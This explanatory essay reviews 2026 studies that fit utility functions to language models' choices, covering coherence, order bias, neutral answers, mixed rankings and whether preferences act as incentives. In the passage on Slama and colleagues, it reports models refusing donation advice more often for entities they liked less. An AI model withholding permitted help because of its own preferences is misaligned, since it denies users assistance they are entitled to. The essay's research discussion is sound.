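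In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a replication with 20 newer language models. Each model chose between tasks and had to start work on the one it chose. The researchers fitted a logit instead of a probit. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, got a different result with a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had language models compare each version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model has coherent values, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement. On average, the whole sequence of seven versions met this condition in only 59.5 per cent of cases. The models did recognise which version was better, since they chose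 it in 97.3 per cent of direct comparisons.

Larger models did not reliably have a higher share of sequences with no reversal. The table shows this share for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before answering.

| Language model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

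Reasoning also helped two of the three other language models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

The test is strict, because one small dip among seven win rates counts as a failure. The rates mostly rose as the versions improved, and a curve that never falls explained about 93 per cent of their variation. A Thurstonian model with unequal variances could also predict some of the dips, as the example of x, y and z shows. The two findings on scale are therefore compatible, since larger language models may rank very different outcomes more consistently without becoming better at placing small variations of an outcome in that ranking.

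### What the noise stands for

Some of the noise comes from the way language models produce text. They give each possible next word a score, divide the scores by a setting called temperature, and draw a word at random with probabilities that follow the softmax formula. If this were the only source of noise, the choices would follow a logit, and halving the temperature would double the fitted utilities without any change in the language model. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities fitted at different temperatures, so the relative positions of the outcomes are stable, but a correlation would not reveal a change in scale. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum post about utilities for tasks, reports a correlation of 0.94 between an original run and three repetitions with different random seeds.

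Order effects are a larger problem. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It always preferred the car to $1,000 and always preferred $10,000 to the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o always picks the first option when it is indifferent but has to choose. Averaging over the two orders gives each option a 50 per cent share in such cases, and it improved held-out accuracy for many language models.

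A fixed bonus for the option listed first would produce the same answers, and averaging would improve the fit in that case too. The bonus would decide any choice with a utility gap smaller than the bonus, so a 50 per cent share would not mean that the gap was zero. This is the earlier problem of noise that takes only two values, except that the order of the options replaces the random draw.

Averaging choices over both orders of the options keeps the ranking of outcomes correct, but a position bonus still distorts the utility gaps between them, which matter for trade-offs. Suppose the difference in noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the option listed first gets a utility bonus of 1.5. An outcome that is better by 1 wins 99.4 per cent of the time when it comes first and 30.9 per cent when it comes second. The average of 65.1 per cent implies a gap of 0.39. A true gap of 2 shrinks to 1.02,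 so it looks 2.6 times as large as the other gap instead of twice as large. Wang and colleagues avoid this distortion by estimating the position bonus as a separate parameter, and they found large bonuses in several language models.

Mazeika and colleagues also rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The mean utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, and differences that large can keep a correlation high even if outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks.

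Changing the situation described can affect a model's choices more than rephrasing the description. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had language models divide money between themselves and another party. Most favoured equal splits, but hiding the social context shifted them towards maximising their own payoff.

### Allowing a neutral answer

Forcing an indifferent language model to choose may create a preference that it would not otherwise express. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from the 11 countries in the exchange-rate study. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

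The paper concludes that the hierarchy is largely a product of the question format. The result shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on the options it is given, but it doesn't prove that the forced choices are arbitrary. An agent with small, stable preferences might choose the neutral answer whenever it can and still rank the countries consistently when it can't. GPT-4o's training may also have taught it to say that all lives have equal value. The paper averages ratings instead of fitting utilities, so it doesn't test the ten-to-one exchange rate directly.

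Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 language models on 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They compared each model's ranking of the values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its choices in detailed dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "Equal Preference" or "Depends", the models gave one of these answers 48.2 to 100 per cent of the time. Leaving those answers out made the two rankings agree much better. For the largest Llama 3.1, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that forced answers mix real preferences with arbitrary ones. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, so few definite choices remained that the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

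A utility model could include the neutral answer, for example by assuming that the agent gives it whenever two noisy utilities differ by less than a threshold. The researcher could then estimate the threshold along with the means instead of treating indifference as noise.

### One ranking or several

The apparent noise could also come from a mixture of different rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared seven language models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They checked a condition that holds whenever every item has the same noise: if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. The choices violated this condition more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

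This result does not rule out the model in *Utility Engineering*, because options with unequal variances can also violate the condition, as x, y and z do. Cycles are stronger evidence against the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Gaussian noise around a single set of means cannot produce such a cycle, whatever its variances and correlations, because the option with the higher mean in each pair is chosen more than half the time.

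Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws one of several rankings each time it answers and makes logit errors around that ranking. This mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. In the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

However, a model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B also had an effective number of 4.9 when it compared city populations, a question with correct answers, so the extra rankings there presumably describe patterns of error. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the highest estimates are the least reliable.

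### Two further uses

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the method to compare GPT-5.1's preferences with those of experts. A panel of 23 experts rated 48 principles for AI in teaching. Autenrieth turned each principle into three scenarios, one following it, one neutral and one contradicting it, and queried GPT-5.1 ten times on each of the 10,296 pairs of the 144 scenarios, for a total of 102,960 queries. The fitted utilities agreed with GPT-5.1's preference in 92.79 per cent of pairs, and 99.78 per cent of sampled triples had no cycle.

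GPT-5.1 largely agreed with the experts where they agreed with one another. It also took consistent positions where the experts disagreed, such as favouring emotional responsiveness. Only 5.9 per cent of the experts preferred that AI provide emotional support directly, while 47.1 per cent preferred that it refer the learner to a person and the rest wanted both. Consistency was high partly because many pairs compared a scenario that follows a principle with one that violates a principle.

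*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian utilities to detect damage from training. Researchers sometimes give a language model new beliefs by training it on invented documents, and they usually train the finished chatbot directly. Nutter and colleagues instead train an earlier version, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and add the resulting changes to the finished chatbot, which they call grafting.

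To check whether unrelated preferences survive, they fit utilities to choices among 500 items, with the same fixed variance for every item. They average |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other, and express the result as a percentage. The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfectly consistent ones. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 65.3 to 33.4 after direct training and to 44.5 after grafting. These scores correspond to average probabilities of choosing the favoured item of 83, 67 and 72 per cent, respectively.

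Gaussian utilities can be fitted to a language model's choices even if they don't describe anything the model cares about. Because the variance is fixed, weaker preferences and noisier answers both appear as smaller differences between the means, so the fit can't distinguish them.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities affect how well a language model works. They fitted utilities for seven language models in four domains: government policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. Each of the 28 fits predicted more than 85 per cent of held-out choices, and the average was 94.4 per cent.

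Each language model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the instructions and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, read each pair of pieces in both orders and judged which was better. The main comparison used 8,400 pairs.

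Zhou and Ackerman tried other changes to the instructions, to check that the quality of the work could change and that the judges would notice.

| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins for the version tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Explicit appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
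| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-utility outcome showed no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of language model and task, while the appeal for effort showed a reliable benefit in 25 of them. Offering a preferred outcome did no better than offering none. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a language model or affect its behaviour in other contexts.

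The controls make it unlikely that the language models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. The upper end of the interval also rules out more than a small average effect. But the promised outcomes may have been too similar to affect the work differently. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcome saved lives, and accurate predictions show that the ranking is consistent but not that the gaps are large. The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised consequence can affect the work, although Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that training had probably taught the language models to avoid.

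### Consistent answers or values that guide action

Critics object that a good fit shows only that a model's answers are consistent. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosophical point that such representations are easy to obtain, because a utility function can represent any set of transitive choices. For example, a program that always picked the outcome earlier in the alphabet would make choices without cycles. Its fitted utilities would predict its choices on new pairs almost perfectly, though nobody would say that it valued the outcomes it picked.

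Defenders of the measure reply that the utilities predict more than the answers used to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues point to the open-ended choices, and to simple linear formulas that recover the utilities from a language model's internal activity. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, provide evidence from advice to users. They ranked 72 entities by each of five language models' preferences. In separate conversations, they then asked the models which entities a user should donate to, without instructing them to act on their preferences. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less.

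Advice about which of two entities to support is close to the original question, and the results for other kinds of tasks were much weaker. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for an entity, two language models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required using tools, preferences had no detectable effect.

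Evidence about internal causes supports the defenders more directly. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two language models that tracks which tasks they choose, even when instructions change their preferences. According to a longer summary from MATS, a research training programme, pushing the activity of Gemma-3-27B along this direction changed its choices. The direction therefore helps to produce the choices rather than only correlating with them. But the test again measured choices between tasks, not how hard the model worked on them.

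A reader made a similar argument in *do llms have desires*, a forum discussion of the June study, citing evidence that language models choose the tasks they report wanting to do. One of the study's authors replied that when a language model reports liking a task, it may be predicting how well it will perform. The June study avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

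*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests whether preferences fitted to a language model's answers to questions predict its actions in games. It compares the predictions with the model's choices in the final round of each game, when the model no longer has any reason to plan ahead. The predictions and choices differed most consistently in how much money the model earned for itself. Differences in the partner's payoff and in the effect on the environment varied by game and by model.
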